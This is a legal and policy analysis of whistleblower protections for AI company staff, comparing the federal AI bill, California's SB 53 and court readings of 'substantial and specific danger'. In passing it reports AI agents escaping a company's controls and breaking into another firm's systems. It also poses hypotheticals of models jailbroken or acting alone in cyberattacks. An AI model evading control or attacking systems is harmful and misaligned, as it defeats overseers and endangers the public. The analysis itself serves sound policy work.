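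The U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would prevent any contract or condition of employment from waiving or altering the rights it creates. Bullock and Arnold think this clearly resolves the problem of nondisclosure agreements. They are probably right about reports that the bill protects, since a right to report a danger would mean little if the company could recover damages from anyone who used it.

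But a clause about waivers does not obviously affect trade secret liability, because federal and state statutes impose it. The bill does not mention trade secrets or amend the 2016 immunity, and it protects only a "lawful act" by the whistleblower. A company could argue that disclosing a trade secret without immunity is unlawful, so the bill does not protect the report. Because the 2016 immunity requires a violation, an employee who disclosed a trade secret to report a danger that broke no law would lose the bill's protection if that argument succeeded.

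The employee would have the better argument, because warnings about AI models will often contain confidential technical information, and the company's reading would make much of the new protection useless. The word "lawful" is better read as limiting how employees behave, for example by excluding those who steal files. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same phrase about people who report fraud.

Even if the employee won that argument, the bill might not protect them from a trade secret lawsuit. It prohibits discrimination in the terms of employment or "post-employment". Suing a former employee might count as such discrimination, or as a threat, but the bill does not expressly give immunity. Congress could settle the matter with one sentence extending the 2016 immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger. The EU's whistleblower directive already does something similar for breaches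 of EU law, removing liability for a report if the person had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal a breach.

### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to want confidentiality. A model can cost a great deal to train, but a rival or foreign government that obtained its weights could run it without paying for the training. LawAI adds that developers would have less reason to invest in research if competitors could quickly get their breakthroughs by hiring their staff.

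A confidential report to the government need not create these risks. An employee can usually explain a danger without handing over the weights, so a statute could exclude disclosure of the weights from protection with little loss. Technical detail is harder to deal with, because the agency in the test case might want the exact jailbreaking prompts to check the evaluators' claim, and those prompts are also what an attacker would most want.

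A secure government channel is the obvious answer to companies' fears for their secrets. LawAI suggests that a law could protect only reports to a designated office or hotline that can handle them safely. Companies could fairly reply that governments also suffer leaks and break-ins, which is a reason to fund the office properly and limit access to reports.

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) takes some precautions of this kind. It exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security when they forward reports to other parts of government. Officials may still forward the reports despite these risks, and the bill does not give employees immunity from trade secret claims.

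### Making agreements void or banning them

A legislature can void agreements that waive whistleblower rights, or it can forbid companies to use them. Sarbanes-Oxley takes the first approach. In 2010, Congress added a clause to *§ 1514A* of the U.S. Code under which no "agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" may waive the rights the section provides. The federal AI bill copies most of this wording and adds that no agreement may "alter" the rights in the bill. The addition could matter if a company let staff report to the government but required them to ask permission first, as OpenAI allegedly did. The company might argue that nobody had waived anything, but it would have altered the right to report.

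SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents covered employees from making protected reports. An earlier version did not mention contracts, and LawAI warned that it probably would not cover nondisclosure agreements with individual employees. The final Act closed this gap by including contracts. A separate provision forbids developers to enter into contracts that stop covered employees from reporting violations of law under section 1102.5.

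LawAI considers it less controversial to make agreements unenforceable than to ban them. But if the agreements are only unenforceable, companies have little reason to remove the terms. An employee is more likely to read the contract than the statute, and may obey a term that no court would enforce. A ban allows a regulator or court to act before the term has kept anyone from reporting, so it seems better to use both.

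Legal clarity can matter to whistleblowers apart from money. In remarks published in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo recalled how much he and his wife had wanted to know whether they were "legally in the clear". SB 53 helps a little by requiring frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights.

| Law or bill | Effect on agreements | Whose reports | Does it help with lawful dangers? |
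|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Waivers have no effect | Mainly employees of listed companies | No: fraud and breaches of SEC rules only |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Bans agreements that impede reports to the SEC | Anyone reporting to the SEC | No: possible securities violations only |
| SB 53 | Bans rules, policies and contracts that prevent protected reports | Covered employees of frontier developers | Only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk |
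| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Waivers and alterations have no effect | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

SB 53 may be weaker against exit agreements than against those that staff sign when they join. It defines a covered employee as "an employee" with certain responsibilities and does not mention former employees. A company could argue that someone who signs an agreement a week after leaving is no longer covered. The federal bill expressly includes former employees.

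None of these laws would clearly have protected Kokotajlo's decision in 2024. He risked his equity by refusing to sign an agreement, not by making a report, and he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public. If the federal bill had been in force, he could have signed, kept his equity and still warned Congress about a substantial and specific danger. But the agreement might have stopped him from telling anyone else. To protect people who refuse to sign, a legislature would have to forbid companies from making vested equity conditional on a promise of silence.

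## Defining which dangers may be reported

A ban on silencing agreements helps only people whose reports the law protects. A legislature that wants to protect reports of dangers that break no law must therefore decide which dangers count. California chose a short list of catastrophes that must meet a minimum number of casualties. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would use an older and looser phrase, "substantial and specific danger", which already applies to federal civil servants. Other proposals go further, partly because courts have not clearly read that phrase to cover a small chance of an enormous disaster.

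### California's catastrophic risk

SB 53 protects a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work has created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk must meet four conditions:

1. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data).
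2. That activity would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
3. The harm would come from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model would do at least one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

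The definition excludes risks from information that anyone can find elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The definition is broad in some respects. An employee doesn't have to identify a broken law, and the words "development" and "storage" cover dangers inside the laboratory as well as those after a release. It also sets no minimum probability, so a 1% chance of an engineered pandemic could well count as "material".

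The other conditions exclude a great deal, as some examples show.

- **49 deaths.** Evaluators expect a model acting alone to cut off a hospital's power, and their worst estimate is 49 deaths and no other serious injuries. The risk falls two people short. LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented, and notes that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.
- **Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents.** A model is likely to attack 60 hospitals over a year, killing five people each time. The total is 300 deaths, but no single incident kills more than 50.
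- **A cyberattack directed by a human.** A criminal uses a model to attack a city's water supply and approves each step, and thousands of people could die. LawAI reads the Act as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. If the same criminal used the model to make a biological weapon, the Act would cover the risk, because the clause on weapons does not require the model to act alone.
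- **Conventional explosives.** LawAI imagines a model that gives extremely effective guidance on building ordinary bombs and using them in terrorist attacks. Ordinary bombs are not on the list of weapons.
- **A huge theft.** A model acting alone might steal $2 billion from banks. That would be a catastrophic risk, but the employee who reported it might still lack protection, because a theft of money may not endanger public health or safety.

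In version A of the test case, SB 53 probably does not protect the employee. The evaluators expect damage of tens of millions of dollars, far below $1 billion, and users would direct the attacks.

The employee could argue that an attack that cripples critical infrastructure might kill more than 50 people even if it destroys little property. The employee could also argue that a user who types one instruction and leaves the model to plan and carry out the attack has not meaningfully supervised it. The second argument becomes stronger as models do more of the work themselves, but the employee would have to win on both points.

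In version B, section 1102.5 still protects an employee who reports that the company deceived its customers. SB 53's ban on false statements may add little, because it concerns statements about catastrophic risk, and the company could argue that these cyberattacks did not pose a catastrophic risk.

A danger may fall short of the required level of harm even when its cause is on the list. OpenAI's agents acted without supervision and escaped the company's controls when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. An engineer who had foreseen this in June would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that such a break-in could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion in property.

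### How the definition changed before it passed

SB 53's threshold for deaths and injuries fell by half during 2025, but the definition as a whole narrowed in several ways. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the first amendments to 27 February. The early version that LawAI analysed used the term "critical risk". The July version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), changed this to "catastrophic risk" but kept the original threshold.

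| | July 2025 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
| Events that count | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
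| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| What the employee must have cause to believe | The developer's activities pose a catastrophic risk | The activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |

Under the July draft, the attacks on 60 hospitals might have counted as one course of conduct, and a model that helped a criminal attack a water supply would have counted as assisting in a cyberattack. The employee in version A would have met the condition about causes and would have had to argue only about the scale of the harm. The change in the last row may matter as much as the others, because the final wording lets a company argue that a risk was catastrophic but not "specific".

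When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill again in September, it said legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The changes included tighter definitions and the exclusions for public information and lawful federal activity. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. The wording therefore reflects what could pass, so it is weak evidence that anyone thought 49 deaths too few to report.

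### The federal bill's two categories

The U.S. Senate bill has no minimum number of casualties. It would protect reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

An AI security vulnerability is any failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. "Emerging" technology means a system whose performance, complexity or autonomy is at or beyond the state of the art at the time. So an engineer could report that a server holding a leading model's weights had a weak password, without showing that a theft would hurt anyone.

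The term "AI violation" covers violations of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI. It also covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The security category does not cover the test case, because weak safeguards let users misuse the model but do not let anyone steal it. In version A the employee would have to rely on the clause about danger, and would have a good case because the evaluators have identified the danger and the company has responded with safeguards that its own staff think an attacker could easily get around. In version B the employee could also report the deception of customers as a violation of federal law, and so would gain the protection that the Federal Trade Commission Act does not give.

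The bill also covers harms that have little to do with frontier AI research. In *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Gantt gives the example of an employee who learns that a model encourages emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes. He thinks this would probably not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but would certainly be a substantial and specific danger to public health. "Certainly" may be too strong, since a company would dispute how often the model is to blame, but the employee could at least argue that the bill applies.

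The bill defines the violation as the failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself, which could leave employees who report early unprotected. If an evaluator discovers a serious flaw on Monday and calls a federal agency on Tuesday, the company may not have failed to do anything yet. The Whistleblower Protection Act and the Illinois statute have no such condition. Referring only to the danger would be safer for these employees, though the sponsors may have wanted to give companies a chance to fix problems.

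The first kind of AI violation also covers only breaches of federal law. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would have to rely on state law for protection, unless the breach was also a failure to respond to a danger.

### What courts mean by "substantial and specific"

The phrase comes from the law on federal employees, and the Federal Circuit considered its meaning in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told a Washington Post reporter and a congressional staffer that her force did not have enough money or officers, and that this put the public at risk. The Interior Department placed her on leave, then fired her in July 2004.

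The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, rejected her whistleblower claim. It treated her remarks as a policy disagreement, and it would protect such a disagreement only if the policy's legitimacy was "not debatable among reasonable people".

The Federal Circuit, which reviewed the decision on appeal, held that the Board had wrongly used the test for claims of gross mismanagement, which the Whistleblower Protection Act lists separately from danger. Someone who disagrees with a policy may also reveal a danger that results from it.

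AI staff would benefit a good deal if courts followed *Chambers*. A company could not then defeat a claim just by calling the release of a model a matter of judgement, as long as the employee had reported a sufficiently serious and definite consequence of releasing it.

The court named three factors that help to decide whether a danger is serious and definite enough:

- **Likelihood.** The law should not protect a report if harm could result only "under speculative or improbable conditions".
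- **Timing.** Harm in the immediate or near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- **Severity.** The court looks at the potential consequences.

It linked likelihood and timing to the word "specific" and severity to "substantial". It also quoted an earlier Board decision that refused protection to reports of a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" involving no particular person, place or thing.

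The case returned to the Federal Circuit two years later. In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010), the court held that the Act protected Chambers's statement that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The statement identified a cause and a serious result that had already happened. But the Act did not protect her remark, in the same interview, that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because that remark alone revealed no danger.

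Employees do not have to wait for an accident before reporting a danger. The 2010 opinion cites a body armour designer who warned that real landmines posed a much greater threat than the one he had been told to design for. It also cites an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons, who objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without the right training. Both employees warned of harm that might still be prevented and gave detailed reasons to expect it.

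*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. *Chambers* supports this, since road accidents were enough in that case. But it helps less when an employee warns of a catastrophe that will probably never happen.

The employee in version A should satisfy all three factors. The evaluators found that a little jailbreaking is enough to enable the attacks, the model is already on the market, and the attacks could cripple critical infrastructure. A report made a week before release would also have a good chance of qualifying if the company had already settled the release date and the safeguards. A warning about the dangers of a model planned for two years from now would probably not qualify, because nobody could yet describe the model or its safeguards in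 any detail.

### A small chance of a vast harm

Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 1% chance that a model will help someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, far more than any road patrol could prevent. Would that risk count as a "substantial and specific danger"?

On a strict reading of *Chambers*, the law would not protect a report of a danger that could kill people but is unlikely to. The possible deaths make the danger substantial, but the law also requires it to be specific, and severity cannot make up for a lack of likelihood. The 2010 opinion supports this reading because it describes the successful cases as ones where harm had already occurred or was likely in the reasonably foreseeable future.

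But an example the court quoted suggests the opposite. A Senate committee explained in 1978 that general criticism of the Environmental Protection Agency for doing too little would not be protected, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer's allegation that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would be.

A faulty cooling system may never cause a disaster. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Commission expects reactor designs to keep large-scale core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. If the fault made a meltdown ten times as likely as that limit allows, the chance would be one in 1,000 each year, or about 4% over 40 years. The committee did not suggest the engineer had to show that a meltdown was more likely than not.

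The engineer's report was stronger because it described a definite defect, but an AI evaluator can often describe one too. The phrase "speculative or improbable conditions" seems best read as excluding far-fetched chains of events, not every harm that will probably be avoided. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards failed in 30 of 100 attempts, and that the model then corrected the mistakes a novice would make with a particular virus. That is much more like the report about the cooling system than like a bare estimate of 1%.

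The company could reply that a disaster can be improbable even if none of the conditions it requires is far-fetched. Suppose a disaster requires four things: a person who wants to cause it, a successful jailbreak, enough laboratory skill and police who fail to notice. If each has a one in three chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is one in 81. Neither *Chambers* opinion had to decide how to treat such a case.

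Courts would not necessarily apply the same answer to the federal bill, either. They usually give a borrowed phrase its established meaning, but the bill refers to a danger that AI "may pose", which could suggest a lower standard of likelihood. Other federal appeals courts would also hear many of the cases, and the Federal Circuit's decisions do not bind them. Congress could remove much of the doubt by requiring courts to weigh the likelihood of a harm against its severity, and by stating that a catastrophic harm need not be probable.

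Even with that addition, a general forecast would probably not qualify. The fired OpenAI researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans describes the worst possible harm, but without more detail it gives an official no model, defect or decision to investigate.

### Proposals that go further

The most direct answer to the problem of low probabilities is to change the test to whether the employee reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This test comes from H. Wu's paper *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), and Hastings-Woodhouse suggested it for contractors.

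Wu's test concerns the effect of the report, not the overall likelihood of the disaster. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a pandemic which would kill a million people has a 1% chance of happening, and that warning an agency would reduce this to 0.8%. The warning would save 2,000 lives in expectation, so it meets the test. The test also handles dangerous disclosures sensibly, since an employee who posted a working jailbreak online could hardly claim a reasonable belief that doing so made a catastrophe less likely.

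The test depends on what the recipient of a report can do, and LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law. A company could argue that a report to an official without power to act would not reduce any risk. The test also sets no minimum reduction, so an employee might claim protection for almost any document about safety. Requiring a "material" reduction would help, though courts would then have to estimate how much a report reduced the risk.

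The word "catastrophic" also needs a definition. Under SB 53's definition, Wu's test alone might not protect the employee in version A. Wu's test therefore works best as an addition to the existing test, so that staff can report both likely ordinary dangers and unlikely catastrophic ones.

A 2025 Colorado bill, HB25-1212, took a simpler approach by protecting employees who report a "substantial risk to public safety or security", even if the developer has complied with every law (quoted in Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*). The bill left out the word "specific", which the Federal Circuit had interpreted in terms of how likely the harm is and how soon it could occur. Under the bill's wording, a court could consider a risk's probability and severity together, though it might still refuse to call a 1% risk substantial.

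In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, the AIWI guide to best practice, Ganz and Koch (2026) would protect reports of danger to public safety, health or national security, whatever the cause. If legislators insist on a numerical threshold like the one in California's SB 53, Ganz and Koch advise dropping the list of causes. Protection would then extend to reports about conventional explosives and human-directed cyberattacks, if the expected harm was large enough. This would improve considerably on SB 53 and add little complexity, since 500 deaths are just as serious when a human gave the instructions.

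Some ambitious-sounding proposals would protect fewer reports of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would protect people who give credible information about treaty violations or other activities that pose "a serious risk of human extinction". The treaty would ban much AI research, so many dangerous activities would become violations. But the employee in version A, who fears an attack on infrastructure, could not honestly describe such an attack as a risk of extinction.

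Another idea is to protect staff who report that a company has broken its own safety policy. Bullock and Arnold objected to a draft of the California experts' report because it seemed to limit protection for lawful dangers to such cases. That rule would discourage companies from making promises, since staff would have more to report under a strict policy and nothing to report without one. A policy breach can be useful evidence of danger, but it is a poor condition for protection.

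The table applies three of these tests to some possible warnings. It assumes that the employee meets the other requirements of each law.

| Warning | SB 53 | Federal bill | Wu's test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test case, version A | Probably not protected | Probably protected | Depends on the meaning of "catastrophic" |
| A model acting alone may cause 49 deaths in one attack | Not protected | Protected if the company fails to respond appropriately | Depends on the meaning of "catastrophic" |
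| A definite flaw creates a 1% chance of a million deaths from a biological weapon | Arguable, if the danger is "specific" | Arguable, for the same reason | Protected, if reporting would reduce the chance |
| A chatbot contributes to psychotic episodes | Not protected | Probably protected, with good evidence | Probably not protected |
| Weak security could let a foreign government steal a leading model | Only if the theft could lead to a listed catastrophe | Protected | Only if reporting would make a catastrophe less likely |

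### Honest belief and reasonable belief

A legislature must also decide how strong the employee's grounds for the warning have to be. A good faith standard usually requires only honesty, while a reasonable belief standard also requires grounds that would persuade a sensible person. The railroad and Illinois statutes protect reports of danger under the looser good faith standard.

Suppose a junior evaluator sees a model score 90% on a test of knowledge about biological weapons and reports a serious danger, not knowing that the test is easy and the answers are in any textbook. The evaluator has acted in good faith, but the belief that the model is dangerous may not be reasonable. The usual federal standard takes account of facts that the employee could easily have found out, and any colleague could have explained the score.

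A whistleblower's expertise affects whether their belief counts as reasonable. The Federal Circuit thought Chambers's belief more reasonable because she had expertise in public safety and knew the areas her officers patrolled. Safety evaluators could make the same argument, since companies employ them to judge these risks. Ganz and Koch would ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in equivalent circumstances, would believe the same. That test seems fairer to junior evaluators, though it could be harder on a senior one who makes an elementary mistake.

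SB 53 uses both standards. A covered employee of a large frontier developer may use its anonymous internal channel on the basis of a good faith belief, but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". LawAI points out that this leaves some permitted reports unprotected. If the junior evaluator reported in good faith but without reasonable cause, and a manager worked out who had written the report, the company could fire the evaluator without breaching the ban. The simplest correction would be to protect anyone who uses the channel in good faith. An honest mistake does little harm if it stays inside the company, which is well placed to explain the mistake to the employee.

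For reports to the government, reasonable belief seems a better standard than good faith. It screens out baseless warnings and directs attention to the evidence instead of the employee's character. A good faith standard can tempt an employer to argue that a whistleblower acted out of resentment, though a resentful employee may still be right about the danger. Ganz and Koch recommend that a statute make motive irrelevant, because employers often use mixed motives to defeat otherwise valid claims.

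The federal bill protects information about conduct that an employee reasonably believes to be a vulnerability or violation. It also protects information about an actual vulnerability or violation. Read literally, this would protect an employee whose report turned out to be correct, even if the employee had poor grounds for believing it.

### Objections to a broad definition

Companies worry that a vague standard would encourage speculative or malicious reports. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, found support for whistleblower protections across all the risk areas it covered, but several experts wanted safeguards against abuse. The problem could be worse in AI than elsewhere, because disagreement about danger is part of the work. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes concerns emerging at frontier companies almost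 every day. If each one could become a protected disclosure, a manager might hesitate to dismiss anyone on a safety team.

The requirement of reasonable belief addresses much of this concern. It does not protect an employee who invents a danger, and a company can still fire someone for poor work after they report a real one. A mistaken report to an agency also does much less harm than a mistaken regulation. The agency can read the report, question the company and close the file while the company keeps selling the model. Federal employees have long worked under the same standard, and in the *Chambers* opinions courts rejected vague complaints under it. However, federal agencies do not compete with each other to release products, so that experience is only a rough guide.

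A numerical threshold can be harder to use, even though it looks more certain. An evaluator may know that a model can shut down a power station but not know whether 30 or 60 people would die. LawAI worries that a threshold this difficult to calculate will discourage people from reporting. It may mainly discourage careful people, who know how uncertain their estimates are.

Narrow definitions also leave out harms that build up gradually. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* criticises SB 53 for ignoring biased hiring software, rising energy costs and damage to children's mental health. The federal bill would probably cover damage to children's mental health, but the other two only if a company had broken a federal law. That limit seems reasonable, because biased hiring may already be illegal and people outside the companies can also see how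 much energy data centres use.

Experts disagree about the risks themselves, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this could make a substantial and specific danger difficult to prove. But the employee has to prove only a reasonable belief that the danger exists. If respected researchers share the employee's view of a particular flaw, their support is evidence that the belief is reasonable, even if other researchers reject it. Disagreement is a bigger problem where the law requires a probability of harm, because a company can find an expert who gives a lower estimate.

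The same uncertainty leads some people to oppose regulating AI until the evidence improves. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the International AI Safety Report on the dilemma that early measures may prove unnecessary but waiting may leave society unprepared. Whistleblower protection largely avoids this dilemma because it lets officials see evidence the company already has, without requiring the government to decide in advance how dangerous a model is.

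The best definition would therefore combine the federal bill's "substantial and specific danger" with an explicit rule for improbable catastrophes. Some employees would still be unsure whether their evidence was good enough to report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) suggests that a dedicated government office could advise people who don't know whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The same office could advise on dangers that break no law, so an evaluator could ask whether a test result was serious enough before deciding to make a formal report.

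## Choosing who may receive a warning and what they can do with it

An evaluator who finds a test result serious enough to report must then choose whom to tell. Most American whistleblower laws protect a report only if it goes to someone on a list, and the people listed have very different powers. A manager may be able to delay a release the same day, but may also be the person who approved it. An attorney general is more independent, but may have no power over a company that has broken no law.

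### Managers

SB 53 protects covered employees who tell a manager about a catastrophic danger. The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois also protect internal reports about lesser dangers, and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do the same nationwide.

Managers can often fix a problem faster than anyone else. Warning them also keeps the company's secrets inside the company and lets colleagues quickly correct a mistake. In its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) argues that ordinary discussions are often the best place for worries about AI safety, because resolving those worries takes a lot of context.

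But many people do not speak up in those discussions. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared damaging their reputations.

Those who do speak up risk retaliation, because the manager knows who complained. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites 2021 figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Of the SEC's successful whistleblowers, 75% had reported internally first, but so had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases it documented.

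The 95% is less alarming than it looks, because most people tell the company first. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not, but the groups differ, so this is only a rough guide. Part of the difference may arise because a company can't punish someone for a confidential report it never hears about.

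In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Other employees who cannot tell which account is right may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

### SB 53's anonymous channel

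SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to give covered employees a way to report catastrophic dangers, or breaches of the Act's transparency rules, anonymously inside the company. Once someone has made a report, the company has two continuing duties:

- Every month, it must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what the company has done in response.
- At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses.

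LawAI points out that the monthly updates show an employee when the company is not dealing with a problem, so the employee can take it to the government instead. The quarterly reports let directors see what worries the staff and whether managers respond.

The Act requires the process to be "reasonable" but does not define the word. A company might have the process run by its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive whose decision the employee is questioning.

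The Act also doesn't expressly forbid companies from looking for the author of an anonymous report, and LawAI thinks they could often identify the person. Suppose 40 people may use the channel and eight of them have tested models for cyberattacks. An anonymous report about the model in the test case would narrow the search to those eight. Opening the channel to all staff would hide the author of a general complaint, but a report full of technical detail would still point to the people who ran the test.

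In version A of the test case, the danger probably does not amount to a catastrophic risk. If so, SB 53 would not require the company to accept the report, send monthly updates or tell its directors, and the employee would have to rely on whatever the company's own policy offered.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. The policy applies to contractors as well as employees, and covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. That clearly includes version A. Staff can report anonymously through a service called the Integrity Line, and OpenAI promises it has no access to data that would identify them.

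The policy is weaker on what happens after the report. If someone reports misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such deadlines for AI safety concerns, and OpenAI writes that its review of them is not a formal investigation. Instead, the compliance team asks whether the right people are making or have made the decision with enough information.

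In version A, the company's leaders might have read the evaluation and released the model anyway. A compliance team following this policy could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision, and close the matter without anyone reconsidering whether the release was too dangerous. The team may instead take the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but it does not have to.

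AIWI also found that the policy does not commit OpenAI to monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. SB 53 requires both anyway, but an employee who read only the policy would not know that. The policy also does not make clear that staff could enforce its promises in court.

Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025. As AIWI describes it, the published part covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework. Staff can report anonymously through another company's software. Reports go to the executive in charge of the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic also promised to monitor and review how well the system works, a commitment AIWI says no other frontier company had made publicly.

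Anthropic also lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it describes only the channel for breaches of its safety commitments as anonymous. An employee who thought the framework itself permitted something dangerous would therefore seem to have no anonymous way to say so.

In January 2026 AIWI still counted Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published their policies. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. Google had disclosed more than the others. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, mentioned Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress.

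The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives each company marks out of 10 for features of its whistleblowing policy. The evidence includes companies' survey answers, so a company can earn marks for rules that the public cannot read.

| Feature of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impartial person or department receives reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
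| The company confirms receipt within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The company gives feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff may report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff may go to the media responsibly as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's scores of 10 for speed may be generous, since the deadlines in its published policy apply to reports of misconduct. Its score of 0 for outside bodies looks harsh, because the policy lets staff report to any government body that enforces the law or has authority to receive reports, though a body that only tests models might meet neither condition.

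All nine companies in the index, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, scored 0 for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work and 0 for checking for retaliation during the year after an investigation. This makes it very hard for an employee to know whether a good policy has ever protected anyone.

### The board

A board of directors can overrule the chief executive, so it is the most powerful recipient inside a company. The Illinois Whistleblower Act expressly protects reports to board members. SB 53 protects reports to "a person with authority over the covered employee", which probably includes the board, though a company might argue that a single director has no such authority.

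If the board hears of employees' warnings only through SB 53's quarterly reports, it may hear too late to act before a release. If an employee reports a danger on 3 April and the company releases the model on 20 April, the directors might not learn of the warning until the end of June.

Directors also need advice from someone other than the executives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Some companies may have better arrangements than they have written down, but an employee deciding whether to trust the board can't rely on unwritten ones.

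Bodies below the board have the same problem. OpenAI may refer a safety concern to its Safety Advisory Group, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the company's leadership can override that group. The institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

### State officials and the limits of their powers

An employee who distrusts the company can go to the state. SB 53 protects covered employees who tell California's attorney general about a catastrophic danger, and lets them use the office's existing whistleblower hotline. The attorney general's staff refer calls to whichever authority seems appropriate.

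When a danger is lawful, there may be no appropriate authority to report it to. The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks SB 53's rules on publishing documents, making truthful statements, reporting incidents and following its own framework. None of these rules forbids releasing a dangerous model. Suppose a company finds that its model gives expert help with making nerve agents, publishes that finding accurately and releases the model in a way that its framework allows. A covered employee who told the attorney general would be well protected against retaliation, but the attorney general would have no violation to take to court and so no clear mandate to intervene.

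Many frameworks are vague, which limits the attorney general's power to enforce the duty to follow them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important steps, including pausing development. A company that promised only to consider a pause has kept its promise even if it considered one only briefly.

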